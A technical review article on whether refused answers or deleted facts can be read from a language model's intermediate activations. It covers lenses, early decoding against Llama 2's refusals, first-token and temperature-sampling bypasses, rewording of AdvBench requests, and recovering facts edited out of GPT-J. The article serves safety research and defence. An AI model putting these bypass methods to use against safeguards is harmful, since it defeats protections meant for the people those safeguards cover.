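# What harmful content can be extracted from a language model's intermediate activations

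## Intermediate activations and who can read them

A large language model continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the calculation again. Each calculation goes through a few dozen steps, called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or word-piece in the passage. These lists are the model's activations, or hidden states, and someone typing into a chat window never sees them.

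A language model's intermediate activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, can hold information that its final text leaves out. People other than the developer can sometimes read or change these numbers. Developers mostly judge a model's safety by its final text, so a chatbot passes if it declines to explain how to steal someone's identity, or no longer states a fact that its developer tried to delete, even if its activations still hold that information.

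### How a transformer builds a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then uses a table to replace each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens. With one vector per token at each layer, a prompt of a thousand tokens produces about 131 million numbers in that model.

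Each layer adds something to these vectors and leaves the old contents in the sum. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

h_next = h + F(h)

where h is the state for one token and F(h) is the update that the layer computes from it. An attention part of the layer brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the state for "bank" can come to reflect a "river" three words back. A feed-forward part then works on each token's state separately. Earlier research, which Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, summarise, places much of a model's factual knowledge in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. Specialists call the running total the residual stream. At the first layer it holds little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last it holds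 a prediction of the next one.

The output step turns that last state into probabilities. The model rescales the state to a standard size (written "norm") and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, which is higher the better the state lines up with that token's row. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

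### The logit lens

Nothing in the arithmetic restricts the output step to the last layer. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied it to the middle layers of GPT-2, and named the trick the logit lens in the post *interpreting GPT*. For a state h at any layer, the lens is

softmax(W norm(h))

which amounts to taking the model's own formula and setting the updates of all later layers to zero. On GPT-2 the earliest layers often gave nonsense, somewhat later ones gave words of the right general kind, and the guesses then improved towards the final answer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for instance, intermediate layers favoured the ending "oreceptor" before the model settled on the correct "oregressive".

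A toy model shows how an answer can be readable in a model's intermediate states but missing from its output. The toy model has a vocabulary of three words, its states are two numbers each, and it omits normalization. The words come from an illustration in Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, in which a developer has altered a model to respond "dummy" to a question whose true answer is Spain. The output rows are (2, 0) for Spain, (0, −1) for France and (−1, 1) for "dummy". A word's score is the product of the first numbers in the state and the word's row, plus the product of their second numbers.

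| State | Scores: Spain, France, "dummy" | Spain | France | "dummy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer (1, 0) | 2, 0, −1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Final layer (−1, 1) | −2, −1, 2 | 2% | 5% | 94% |

For the middle state, e raised to the three scores gives about 7.39, 1 and 0.37, so Spain's probability is 7.39 divided by their total, or 84%. Between the two rows of the table, the later layers added (−2, 1) to the state. This lowered Spain's probability but did not change the weights that had produced (1, 0). Someone who sees only the output and samples it repeatedly would get Spain about once in sixty tries and France more often, with no reason to prefer either. Applying the lens to the middle layer instead puts Spain at the top of the list.

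In a real model, the lens works only if a middle layer stores its content along the same directions as the last layer, and nothing guarantees that. The 2020 post suggested two reasons why GPT-2 tends to keep these directions aligned: each layer adds to the state, so it can easily leave the state unchanged, and a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a model could rotate its states at every layer and still compute exactly the same answers, which would make the lens useless. If the toy model's middle layer stored the same content rotated by a quarter turn, as (0, 1), the lens would give "dummy" 67% and Spain 24%, even though a later layer could rotate the vector back and output Spain.

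Belrose and colleagues found several faults of this kind in the logit lens. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 for the passage they show. It also systematically put too much probability on some words and too little on others. They averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts, compared them with the averages of the model's real output, and found a gap of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the gap between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. On two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

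Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction for each layer:

softmax(W norm(A h + b))

A is a matrix that can rotate and stretch the state, b is a vector that shifts it, and each layer has its own A and b. Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to those of the final layer, and leaves the model unchanged. In the toy case, an A that turns (0, 1) back to (1, 0) restores the probability of Spain to 84%. The tuned lens had much less bias and made better predictions at every depth.

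The tuned lens is poorly suited to finding concealed content because it learns to predict the model's final output, and concealed content is what the model will not output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar problem. When a prompt required an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer, and it was less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps. The paper's Jacobian lens replaces the learned correction with a matrix J that records how a small change at one layer alters the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand ordinary prompts. If J is the identity matrix, the formula is the same as the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, and the Jacobian lens remains readable at earlier layers where the logit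 lens fails. The basic version names only concepts that fit in a single token. It also takes more computation to set up. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that setup requires one backward pass through the model for every number in the state, for each prompt in the average, though this is done only once per model.

With any lens, a word that appears in the middle layers and later vanishes is not in itself a sign that the model suppressed anything. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens on four open models and found that the top predictions at early layers are mostly very common words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only about a third at the final one. Later layers changed some 60 to 80% of the early top predictions while the models were simply continuing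 Wikipedia text. *PatchLens* (2026) also warns that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked word, so finding nothing with a lens is weak evidence that nothing is there. If a lens does find "Spain", the result still needs a comparison, such as how often "Spain" appears for questions with a different answer.

### What refusal training acts on

The most common reason an answer is missing from the output is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In its simplest form, the developer collects ordinary requests with good replies, adds harmful requests paired with polite refusals, and trains the model to imitate all of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a training set with about 5% refusal examples was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. A second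 stage, reinforcement learning, usually follows, in which the model writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

Until 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's models either to comply in full or to refuse outright (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's o3 refused one request but fully answered another that sought the same technical details in more neutral words, so it plainly had the information when it refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer therefore receives no reward however helpful it is, while a high-level answer or a refusal that offers alternatives can still receive a substantial one.

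Both versions of the reward depend on what the model writes. Imitation training likewise raises the probability of each token in the desired reply, and its objective has no term for what a middle layer represents. Training changes weights throughout the network, but only to produce the right output, and a change in a later layer that overrides an earlier layer's contribution is enough to do that.

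Some evidence suggests that refusal works in stages. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three open models to refuse, then swapped activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to see which layers affected the refusal. The largest effects came in late layers in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern for two of the methods was consistent with early layers recognising harm and layers from about the sixteenth onward carrying out the refusal, though this is an interpretation of the layer-by-layer results. The pattern also depended on the training method. When the training examples included written reasoning about why a request was harmful, the refusal signal in two of the three models built up gradually, without a sharp peak.

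### What an attacker may want

An attacker who reads activations may want an answer that the model can produce but has learned to withhold. Success is harder to define here than in the toy example, because a harmful answer usually takes many sentences, and a single suggestive word from a middle layer is not enough to give the attacker usable instructions.

The attacker may instead want knowledge that the developer tried to remove. A developer who claims to have removed knowledge is promising more than one who trains the model to refuse. Patil and colleagues find it problematic for a model to be able to describe how to make a bioweapon but refrain from doing so, and they doubt that refusal training would satisfy a legal demand to delete someone's personal data. They would rather delete the information from the weights, and test the deletion by probing hidden states as well as by asking questions.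 If the secret is a single word, such as a city or a surname, its appearance on a short list of candidates may be enough to do the damage.

An attacker can also try to extract another person's prompt rather than the model's knowledge. A user types in, say, a medical history, and an attacker who holds the resulting activations tries to reconstruct the text. Dong and colleagues set a demanding standard for this, requiring recovery of the meaning and most of the exact tokens. Refusal training and deletion don't protect the user, because the model has to represent the prompt in order to respond to it.

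### Who can read or change activations

Read access lets someone see a model's activations, and write access lets them change the activations while the model runs. Many people have only one of the two.

| Who | Read access | Write access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloader of open weights | Every layer | Every layer | All |
| Customer of a steering service | Little or none | Whatever the service permits | None |
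| Machine in a split or distributed run | States it receives and layers it runs | States it passes on | Its own layers, sometimes all |
| Outside auditor | By agreement, often none | By agreement, more rarely | Usually none |
| Ordinary chat user | None | None | None |

Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download and run, and whoever does so can record or alter the model's activations at any layer. Most experiments on the subject use open-weight models. People with this access also have the most alternatives to reading activations, since they can retrain the model on a few examples of compliance or try many prompts. An extraction method that needs full access has to be compared with those alternatives before it counts as a new danger.

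A steering service keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations to push the model towards a behaviour. Customers can change the activations this way without necessarily seeing any of them.

Large models are split or distributed across devices because they are slow or impossible to run on one. In one arrangement, the user's device runs the first layers and sends the resulting activations, instead of the text, to a server that runs the rest. In another, several servers each hold a block of layers, as in PETAL, which Dong and colleagues cite for models of up to 405 billion parameters. They consider an attacker whose machine follows the protocol faithfully but keeps a copy of the data that passes through it. In PETAL, the attacker also knows the full weights, because the attacker chooses which layers to serve.

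Auditors are outside organisations that test a model for dangerous abilities, often before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts their access into three levels. With black-box access, auditors can send prompts and see outputs. Grey-box access can include a view of activations, and white-box access lets auditors change them too. Most current outside evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose reading the code's phrase "best practice" as black-box access, "the state of the art" as grey-box and "more innovative" methods as white-box. Deeper access makes an auditor more likely to find a dangerous ability that prompting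 misses. If the activations come from real users' conversations, an auditor who sees them may also be able to reconstruct those conversations.

Studies define "black-box" differently, which matters when comparing them. Patil and colleagues use the term for an attacker who sees only sampled text, while Dong and colleagues use it for one who lacks the weights but sees activations. Charnock and colleagues would class this second attacker as grey-box.

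Ordinary chat users can only send and receive text. They can't use a lens because they have no access to the model's intermediate activations, so a finding about middle layers does not by itself make a closed chat service less safe for the public.

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, argue that safety training installs local safeguards at particular layers and does not reduce the harmful capability throughout the model. If they are right, one could conclude that a model is safe only if no layer reveals what the output withholds. That standard is appealing for a model with open weights, because every layer is exposed. But it may be impossible for a useful model to meet, because a model has to register what a request for a dangerous recipe is about in order to refuse it, and this leaves some trace of the subject in its activations. Experiments are needed to determine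 how much more than a trace is there and whether anyone with realistic access can turn it into an answer.

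## Decoding refused requests from earlier layers of Llama 2 and Vicuna

If a model works out a harmful answer and only its last layers replace it with a refusal, taking the output from an earlier layer should recover the answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried this method, which they call early decoding, on Llama 2 13B chat, a 40-layer open-weight model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They concluded that harmful information often remains in the earlier layers when a model refuses, but their figures support only the narrower claim that changing the first token of a reply can sometimes prevent a refusal.

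### The experiment on Llama 2 13B chat

The requests came from AdvBench, a public set of 500 blunt demands, such as asking for step-by-step instructions for stealing someone's identity. The models refused all of them as written, so the researchers had another language model, Google's text-unicorn, reword them to look less hostile while still asking for the same thing. They set aside 100 of the reworded requests for testing. About a tenth had become harmless in the rewording and served as a control. The largest harmful categories were theft, fraud and personal data (28% of the total); discrimination, violence and harassment (20%); and cyber-attacks (19%).

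Text-unicorn also graded each reply yes or no on whether it started to answer the request or showed willingness to, so a cheerful opening followed by useless text could count as an answer. The researchers compared its grades with those of human raters using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.415 among the humans and 0.378 with the automatic rater added. Adding the automatic rater therefore lowered agreement only slightly, but the humans did not agree very well with each other to begin with. The comparison also left out replies that the humans had called uninformative, so it doesn't show how the automatic rater treated gibberish.

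Without any intervention, the model answered 39 of the 100 requests. Nine or ten of those were the harmless ones, so the rewording alone got about 30 harmful requests past the model's training.

For early decoding, the researchers took the model's state at the last token of the prompt, which the model uses to predict the first token of its reply. They tested every other layer from 5 to 39. In each run, they replaced the last layer's state with the state from one of these layers and used the model's output step to decode one token from it. This in effect uses the logit lens to generate the first token. The complete model then generated the rest of the reply as usual.

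Decoding from layer 25, the best single layer, gave a response rate of 40%, which is one more request answered than with no intervention. Rounded to one decimal place, the response rate for harmful requests was 0.3 both with and without early decoding, while the rate for harmless requests fell from 1 to 0.9.

The researchers then counted a request as answered if early decoding from at least one tested layer after layer 13 produced an answer. By this measure, the rate rose to 55% (56% elsewhere in the paper). The difference between 39% and 55% is most of the evidence that earlier layers contain harmful information.

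### Thirteen attempts against one

Thirteen of the tested layers come after layer 13, so each request gets 13 chances in the pooled figure, compared with one in the ordinary figure. Ghandeharioun and colleagues take the gap between the best layer and the pooled result as a sign that different layers hold safeguards against different attacks. But the same gap would appear if every change to the first token had a small chance of changing the reply from refusal to compliance.

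A rough calculation shows how small that chance could be. Suppose that the 55 pooled answers include all 39 requests that the model answers anyway. Early decoding then unlocked 16 of the 61 refused requests, or 26%. This also sits badly with the paper's statement that recovery from early layers works "most of the time" when the model refuses. If each layer had the same independent chance q of unlocking a refused request, then

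1 − (1 − q)^13 = 0.26

and q is about 2.3%. At that rate, any one layer would unlock one or two of the 61, which fits a best-layer result that is one request above normal. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the attempts are not really independent, but the sum needs no specialised safeguards to reproduce the result. The researchers also found that the success of early decoding on a given request varied much more from layer to layer than the success of steering did. Chance tipping would produce that too.

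An obvious alternative to decoding from earlier layers is to ask the model the same thing several times. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) drew ten replies to each prompt from seven newer open models at a high temperature of 2. Of the prompts that a model refuses when it always takes its most probable token, between 14.5% and 38% got at least one coherent reply that did not refuse, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

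The 26% from early decoding falls in the middle of that range. The comparison is loose, because the models, prompts and graders all differ, and some of the refused prompts in the newer study were harmless. Still, drawing ten replies requires only control of the temperature, not access to the model's activations. Until someone tests both methods on the same requests with the same number of attempts, there is little reason to think that early decoding extracts more from a model than repeated sampling does.

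### The "88% higher" figure

The paper also reports that early decoding raised response rates by 88% on average across 39 altered versions of the model. The researchers made these versions by placing statements about the user or the task before the request, or by adding or subtracting a steering vector at layer 13. They compared each version's response rate with and without pooled early decoding, and the ratios averaged 1.88. For the unaltered model, early decoding raised the rate from 39% to 55%, a 41% increase.

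| Version of Llama 2 13B chat | Ordinary response rate | With pooled early decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 39% | 55% |
| Statements that the user is unlawful | 13% | 38% |
| "Prefers coffee to tea" vector added | 45% | 70% |
| "Prefers coffee to tea" vector subtracted | 40% | 77% |
| "Selfish user" vector subtracted | 53% | 79% |

An average of ratios gives a lot of weight to versions that start low. When the statements described the user as unlawful, the model answered only 13% of requests. Pooled early decoding nearly tripled that rate, but the result was still one percentage point below the unaltered model's rate with no attack. A plain average of the percentages rises from 36% to 65%.

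The coffee results matter more than the 88%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues included a preference for coffee over tea as a baseline because it should have no bearing on whether a request is safe to answer. Subtracting that vector changed the ordinary rate by only one point, but adding pooled early decoding brought the rate to 77%, two points below the highest in the comparison. An almost arbitrary disturbance of the activations, followed by 13 attempts at a first token, did about as well as a disturbance chosen for its effect on refusal. This result is harder to explain if each layer withholds a particular kind of content than if many refusals are simply easy to disrupt, in which case one would expect it.

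### How much one token can carry

Where early decoding did produce a harmful answer, the middle layer contributed only the choice of the first token. The intervention replaced only the final state at one position. When the model generates later tokens, its attention uses the states that entered each layer at earlier positions, and the experiment left those unchanged. The middle layer could therefore affect the rest of the reply only through that first token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the choice carries at most 15 bits of information, far too little for a plan with several steps. Anyone who forced the same token at the start of the reply would have got the same text without decoding a middle layer.

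The instructions for the human raters include sample replies to the same hacking request. One opens with the stray fragment "tery." and continues with a numbered plan, while another opens with "publicly." and continues with an apology. Neither fragment contains any part of an answer. The odd openings suggest that early decoding produced these replies. If so, the complete model, including its late layers, generated both the plan and the apology.

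A single token can matter this much because refusals tend to begin alike. Howard and colleagues collected 91 refusals of harmful prompts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and 87 of them began "I'm sorry, but I". Refusal training raises the probability of such openings, but it may do much less to train a model to stop and refuse once a reply has started another way. Qi and colleagues named this weakness shallow safety alignment. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses the term and proposes a defence meant to help models recover from a harmful start. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) infer from the success of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal training) that the safety of a reply depends largely on its first token.

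Influencing the first tokens of a reply can also make a model refuse more often. SafeDecoding, a defence from 2024, uses a second, more cautious model to influence the first two tokens, then lets the original model write the rest on its own. When Howard and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 2, refusals of harmful prompts in one benchmark rose from 86% to 99.7%, but the share of acceptable prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 34%.

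However, a reply that doesn't open with a standard refusal phrase often still refuses. At the same temperature, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used such an opening in only 47% of its replies to harmful prompts that it refuses when it takes the most probable tokens. Yet only about 6% of the replies were coherent and did not refuse. In nearly all the others without a standard opening, the model declined in less usual words. This tendency to refuse anyway may be why early decoding from any single layer of Llama 2 gained so little.

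On the project page, Ghandeharioun and colleagues write more cautiously that the decoding "may bypass safeguards", which is closer to what they measured. Avoiding a refusal is still a safeguard failure, and if the complete model then writes a correct harmful answer, the harm is the same wherever the answer came from. But the source matters to a defender, because removing information from the middle layers would not help against an attack that never reads it from there, whereas training the model to recover from odd openings might.

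### The human-rated study of Llama 2 and Vicuna

An appendix to the same paper describes a study of Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B. Other researchers had made Vicuna by training Meta's first Llama model on conversations that users had shared. The formal definition of the method again replaces the state for the first generated token only, this time with states from layers 1 to 5. Those layers therefore did not produce whole replies, although the appendix describes the method as forcing a model to generate its response from earlier layers.

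The prompts were the original, blunt ones from AdvBench, preceded by an instruction to be helpful and not harmful. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept the prompts whose ordinary reply contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which left 169 for Llama 2 and 157 for Vicuna. They also dropped cases where most raters did not consider the ordinary reply safe. Three raters labelled each reply as harmful, safe or not informative, and 1,933 raters took part in total.

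Both models, especially Vicuna, gave more harmful replies with early decoding. They also gave more uninformative replies, because tokens from such early layers made the text less fluent. The paper shows the proportions only in a chart without printed figures, so the size of either effect is hard to state. Agreement among the raters was low, with an alpha of 0.324, which means they disagreed about two-thirds as often as they would have by labelling at random. They were also instructed to label a reply harmful if it only seemed likely to become harmful.

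Prompt selection is a further problem. The researchers kept only prompts whose ordinary replies were safe, so almost any change was likely to raise the harmful share. A useful comparison would have been replies that started with a random first token, or second ordinary replies sampled at a nonzero temperature. It is also unclear which version of Llama 2 they used. The text describes a model trained with human feedback, but the chart's label, "Llama 2 13b hf", lacks the word "chat" that marks the safety-trained version.

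Even taken at face value, the result fits poorly with the idea of stored answers. The logit lens usually gives nonsense in the first five layers, and a layer that has barely begun to combine the words of a request is unlikely to contain a finished reply. If a nonsense token from layer 1 or 2 can lead to a harmful reply, the most likely reason is that it replaced "I'm sorry" and the complete model continued from there.

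### What the middle layers favour

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to find the top-ranked tokens at each layer for the last token of the prompt. They tested Llama-2-7b-chat, a smaller, 32-layer relative of the model in the early-decoding experiment. The first few layers gave meaningless tokens. From about layer 16 to layer 24, the top tokens had a broad emotional tone, positive for ordinary requests and negative for malicious ones. Later layers turned this into the first word of a reply or a refusal. In the version of the model without safety training, the middle layers instead gave the same neutral words, such as "answer", for very different inputs.

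They also measured how far the middle layers favour the same words for different requests. For a given layer, they listed the five top tokens for each of N malicious requests and found the five tokens that appeared on the most lists. If token t appears on f(t) lists, the layer's consistency is

C = (1/5) × the sum of f(t)/N over those five tokens

A layer with the same five candidates for every request would score 1. In Llama 2 13B chat, the model that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used, layer 25 scored 0.84. On average, then, about four of its five leading candidates came from one small set of words shared by nearly all malicious requests, so the top of the list was mostly generic, with little particular to the request. Layer 25 is also where early decoding worked best. Zhou and colleagues used blunter prompts than Ghandeharioun and colleagues did, but the layers on either side also scored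 high, at 0.78 and 0.85.

Safer models tended to be more consistent. Across seven chat models, the correlation between average consistency and the success rate of jailbreaks was −0.81. Llama 2 13B chat averaged 0.81 and Vicuna 13B averaged 0.36, which fits the stronger effect of early decoding on Vicuna. However, seven models is a small sample, and the two studies used different versions of Vicuna.

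The wording of a refusal appears later still. Howard and colleagues followed it through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 17 refusals, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". "Sorry" was the top prediction in none of them at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23, a little over four-fifths of the way through the model. The word that begins the refusal proper, such as "cannot", was less consistent. It first became the top prediction between layers 19 and 27 in nine of ten cases that the researchers plotted.

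The researchers say that their readout does not show the model deciding to refuse at layer 22 or 23. It applies to the third token of the reply, when the model has already written "I'm", the start of an apology. A simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, whether it would refuse.

Experiments that change activations give mixed evidence on where refusal begins. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) estimates each layer's causal contribution to harmful output in models including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and places the signal to comply or refuse in the final layer. *SafeDepth* (2026) suggests that refusal begins earlier. It copied the layer 16 state at the last prompt token from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on another prompt. With no other change, the model replied that it was "not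 capable of providing tutorials". *SafeDepth* also found that changing how the model handles a single layer while reading the prompt can change whether the final answer is safe.

These newer results somewhat support the view that refusal depends on several layers, but they don't show that the layers before refusal contain a usable answer.

### Evidence for stored answers

Better evidence that refused answers persist comes from decoding the answers themselves. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), researchers used jailbreak prompts to get a model's answers to questions it normally refuses. They then recorded hidden states while the model read innocuous text, and trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, to predict those answers. The probes were often highly accurate, even when the text had nothing to do with the question.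 Here the information must come from the activations, because the model never writes a reply that could supply it.

An attacker would first have to jailbreak the model to get answers for training the probe, and someone who can do that has less need of a probe. The probe also computes only a weighted sum, which is suited to recovering a number or a choice between options but cannot by itself write out a set of instructions. The finding is therefore better evidence of what a model retains after refusal training than of what an attacker would gain by reading its activations.

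A brief search found no replication of early decoding on a current model. The original paper's preliminary tests on a second model, Gemma 7B, cover only steering, so the main figures for early decoding come from 100 requests to one model from 2023. A stronger test would take every token of the reply from the same middle layer, give an ordinary model the same number of attempts, and check whether the harmful content in the replies is correct. In most models the text would probably be incoherent, because their middle layers aren't trained to produce text. Models built to answer from several layers avoid this problem.

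## Recovering facts edited out of GPT-J

A single word from a middle layer can reveal a deleted fact, though it can't convey a set of instructions. Patil and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They edited one fact at a time out of the model's weights, checked that the model had stopped stating it, and then used the logit lens to list 20 candidate answers from the middle layers. With the better of two ways of choosing candidates, the list contained the deleted answer for 38% to 89% of facts, depending on the editing method and the dataset.

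### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

The two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat a matrix in a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. When the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the layer computes a vector k, called a key, at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". It multiplies the key by a matrix W to get a value, Wk, and adds this value to the token's state, where later layers can use it to produce "Paris". To change the answer, the editing method first searches for a new value v* that makes the model give the desired output. It then changes W so that the same key leads to v*. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, give a formula for ROME's change that amounts to

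ΔW = (v* − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is a matrix that summarises the keys the model computes for ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying ΔW by k cancels the fraction and leaves v* − Wk, so the new matrix turns k into exactly v*. Any other key k′ receives the same correction multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k. This factor is close to zero for a key that has little in common with k, so most other facts survive.

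ROME changes layer 6 of GPT-J. MEMIT can edit many facts at once, but for a single fact its only difference from ROME is that it spreads the change over several layers, here 5 to 7. Neither method looks for traces of the old answer elsewhere in the network, and the search for v* takes account only of the model's final output.

These methods normally replace one answer with another. To delete an answer, Patil and colleagues edited the model to output "dummy" instead. They took facts from two public datasets, CounterFact (sentences to complete) and zsRE (short questions based on Wikipedia). They kept only facts that GPT-J answered correctly and whose answer was a single token, which left 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. The edits worked by the usual measures. With ROME on CounterFact, the probability of "dummy" rose by 99.6% of the maximum possible amount, while accuracy on random other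 facts fell by about half a percentage point.

### Twenty candidates

Patil and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the true answer is among B candidates that the attacker obtains from the model, where B is called the attack budget. They give three situations in which a short list would do harm. An attacker may be able to check each candidate, for example by trying passwords on someone's account. An attacker may also be able to act on every candidate, for example by harassing a person at every email address on the list. Finally, the "attacker" may be the person who asked for the deletion, or a regulator. Someone who has asked a developer to delete their work address is unlikely to be satisfied if a simple method reliably narrows it down to 20 candidates.

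Both ways of reading the layers produce such a list. The head projection attack takes the k most probable tokens at each of several layers, so the budget is k times the number of layers. On a separate set of 100 facts, the researchers tried different ways of dividing a budget of 20. The best was to take four tokens at each of five layers, 17 to 21:

B = 4 × 5 = 20

The probability delta attack instead looks for tokens whose probability changes sharply from one layer to the next, because the probability of a deleted answer often rises in the middle layers and falls before the end. In the toy model from the first section, the probability of "Spain" drops from 84% to 2% between the middle and final layers, so a list of the largest drops would include it. For GPT-J, the best version of the attack took the two tokens whose probability rose most at each of ten layers.

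For comparison, the researchers also tried an attack that needs no access to activations. They used a second language model to rephrase each question in four ways, then sampled five answers to each version from the edited GPT-J, again getting 20 candidates.

| Editing method and dataset | Most probable tokens | Largest changes | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 37% | 38% | 29% |
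| ROME, zsRE | 37% | 59% | 13% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 67% | 73% | 49% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 89% | 88% | 29% |

On the same dataset, recovery was much higher after MEMIT than after ROME. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make a model more vulnerable, but their MEMIT edits were also weaker. On CounterFact, the probability of "dummy" rose by only 88% of the possible increase, and accuracy on closely related facts fell by 1 point, compared with 3.8 points for ROME. A weaker edit might leave more of the original fact in the model, regardless of how many layers it covers.

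Reading the activations recovered more than rephrasing in all four cases, by 9 to 59 percentage points. The advantage also depended on the model. After ROME edits on CounterFact, the better lens method recovered 63% of answers from Llama 2 7B, compared with 56% for rephrasing. On the largest GPT-2 model, the figures were 34% and 6%.

These rates are less impressive if the answers are easy to guess. A random list of 20 tokens would almost never include the answer, since it covers only 0.04% of GPT-J's vocabulary, but CounterFact repeats the same kinds of question. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) used a test set of 1,700 CounterFact facts that covered ten kinds of question and had only 204 different answers. Someone who listed the 20 most common answers to each kind would probably get many right without consulting any model. Patil and colleagues used a different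 sample, but their main results lack this comparison, so the table probably overstates how much the activations contributed. With a budget of one candidate, the probability delta attack still succeeded 18% of the time.

Recovery also depended on the replacement text. When the researchers used ROME to make GPT-J say "I don't know" instead of "dummy", recovery from the most probable tokens rose from 37% to 55%. When they inserted a false answer, it rose to 99% on CounterFact. One possible reason is that inserting a false city, for example, keeps other city names among the most probable tokens. The effect isn't general, however, since inserting a false answer on zsRE lowered recovery from 37% to 21%.

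### Defending the middle layers

An ordinary edit changes only what the model outputs, so Patil and colleagues added the middle layers to the objective. Their entropy defence chooses the edit that makes the logit lens as uncertain as possible at layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28. The measure of uncertainty at each layer is the entropy of the lens's probabilities,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. In the toy model, the middle layer's 84%, 11% and 4% have an entropy of about 0.76 bits. The maximum for three words is about 1.58 bits, when each has a probability of one third and the lens gives no hint of the answer.

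With ROME, the defence greatly reduced recovery by both lens methods. On CounterFact, recovery from the most probable tokens fell from 37% to 1.7%, and recovery from the largest changes fell from 38% to 2.4%. On zsRE, both rates fell below 3%. Accuracy on related CounterFact facts dropped by 6.3 points with the defence, compared with 3.8 without it.

Rephrasing the question still recovered 28% of the CounterFact answers, almost the same as before, probably because the defence flattens only the states that the model computes for one particular wording. A different wording produces different states, which the edit may barely affect, so the model can still compute the answer from them. A test that finds nothing at any layer for one prompt therefore doesn't show that the answer is unrecoverable with another.

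Patil and colleagues tried to prevent this by including five rephrasings per fact in the edit. This blocked those exact rephrasings, but an attacker who used others still recovered 29% of the answers. Stronger edits reduced recovery but lowered accuracy on related facts by 27.8 points.

The entropy defence was also much less effective with MEMIT. The lens methods still recovered 34% and 39% of answers on CounterFact, and 40% and 38% on zsRE. Even with ROME, on the largest GPT-2 model, the defence cut recovery based on the most probable tokens from 28% to 6%, but recovery based on the largest changes rose from 34% to 41%.

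A second defence, which uses a margin, has a more modest aim: keeping the answer off the list. If p_answer is the answer's probability at a layer and p_k is that of the kth most probable token, the edit minimises the average over layers of

max(0, p_answer − p_k + m)

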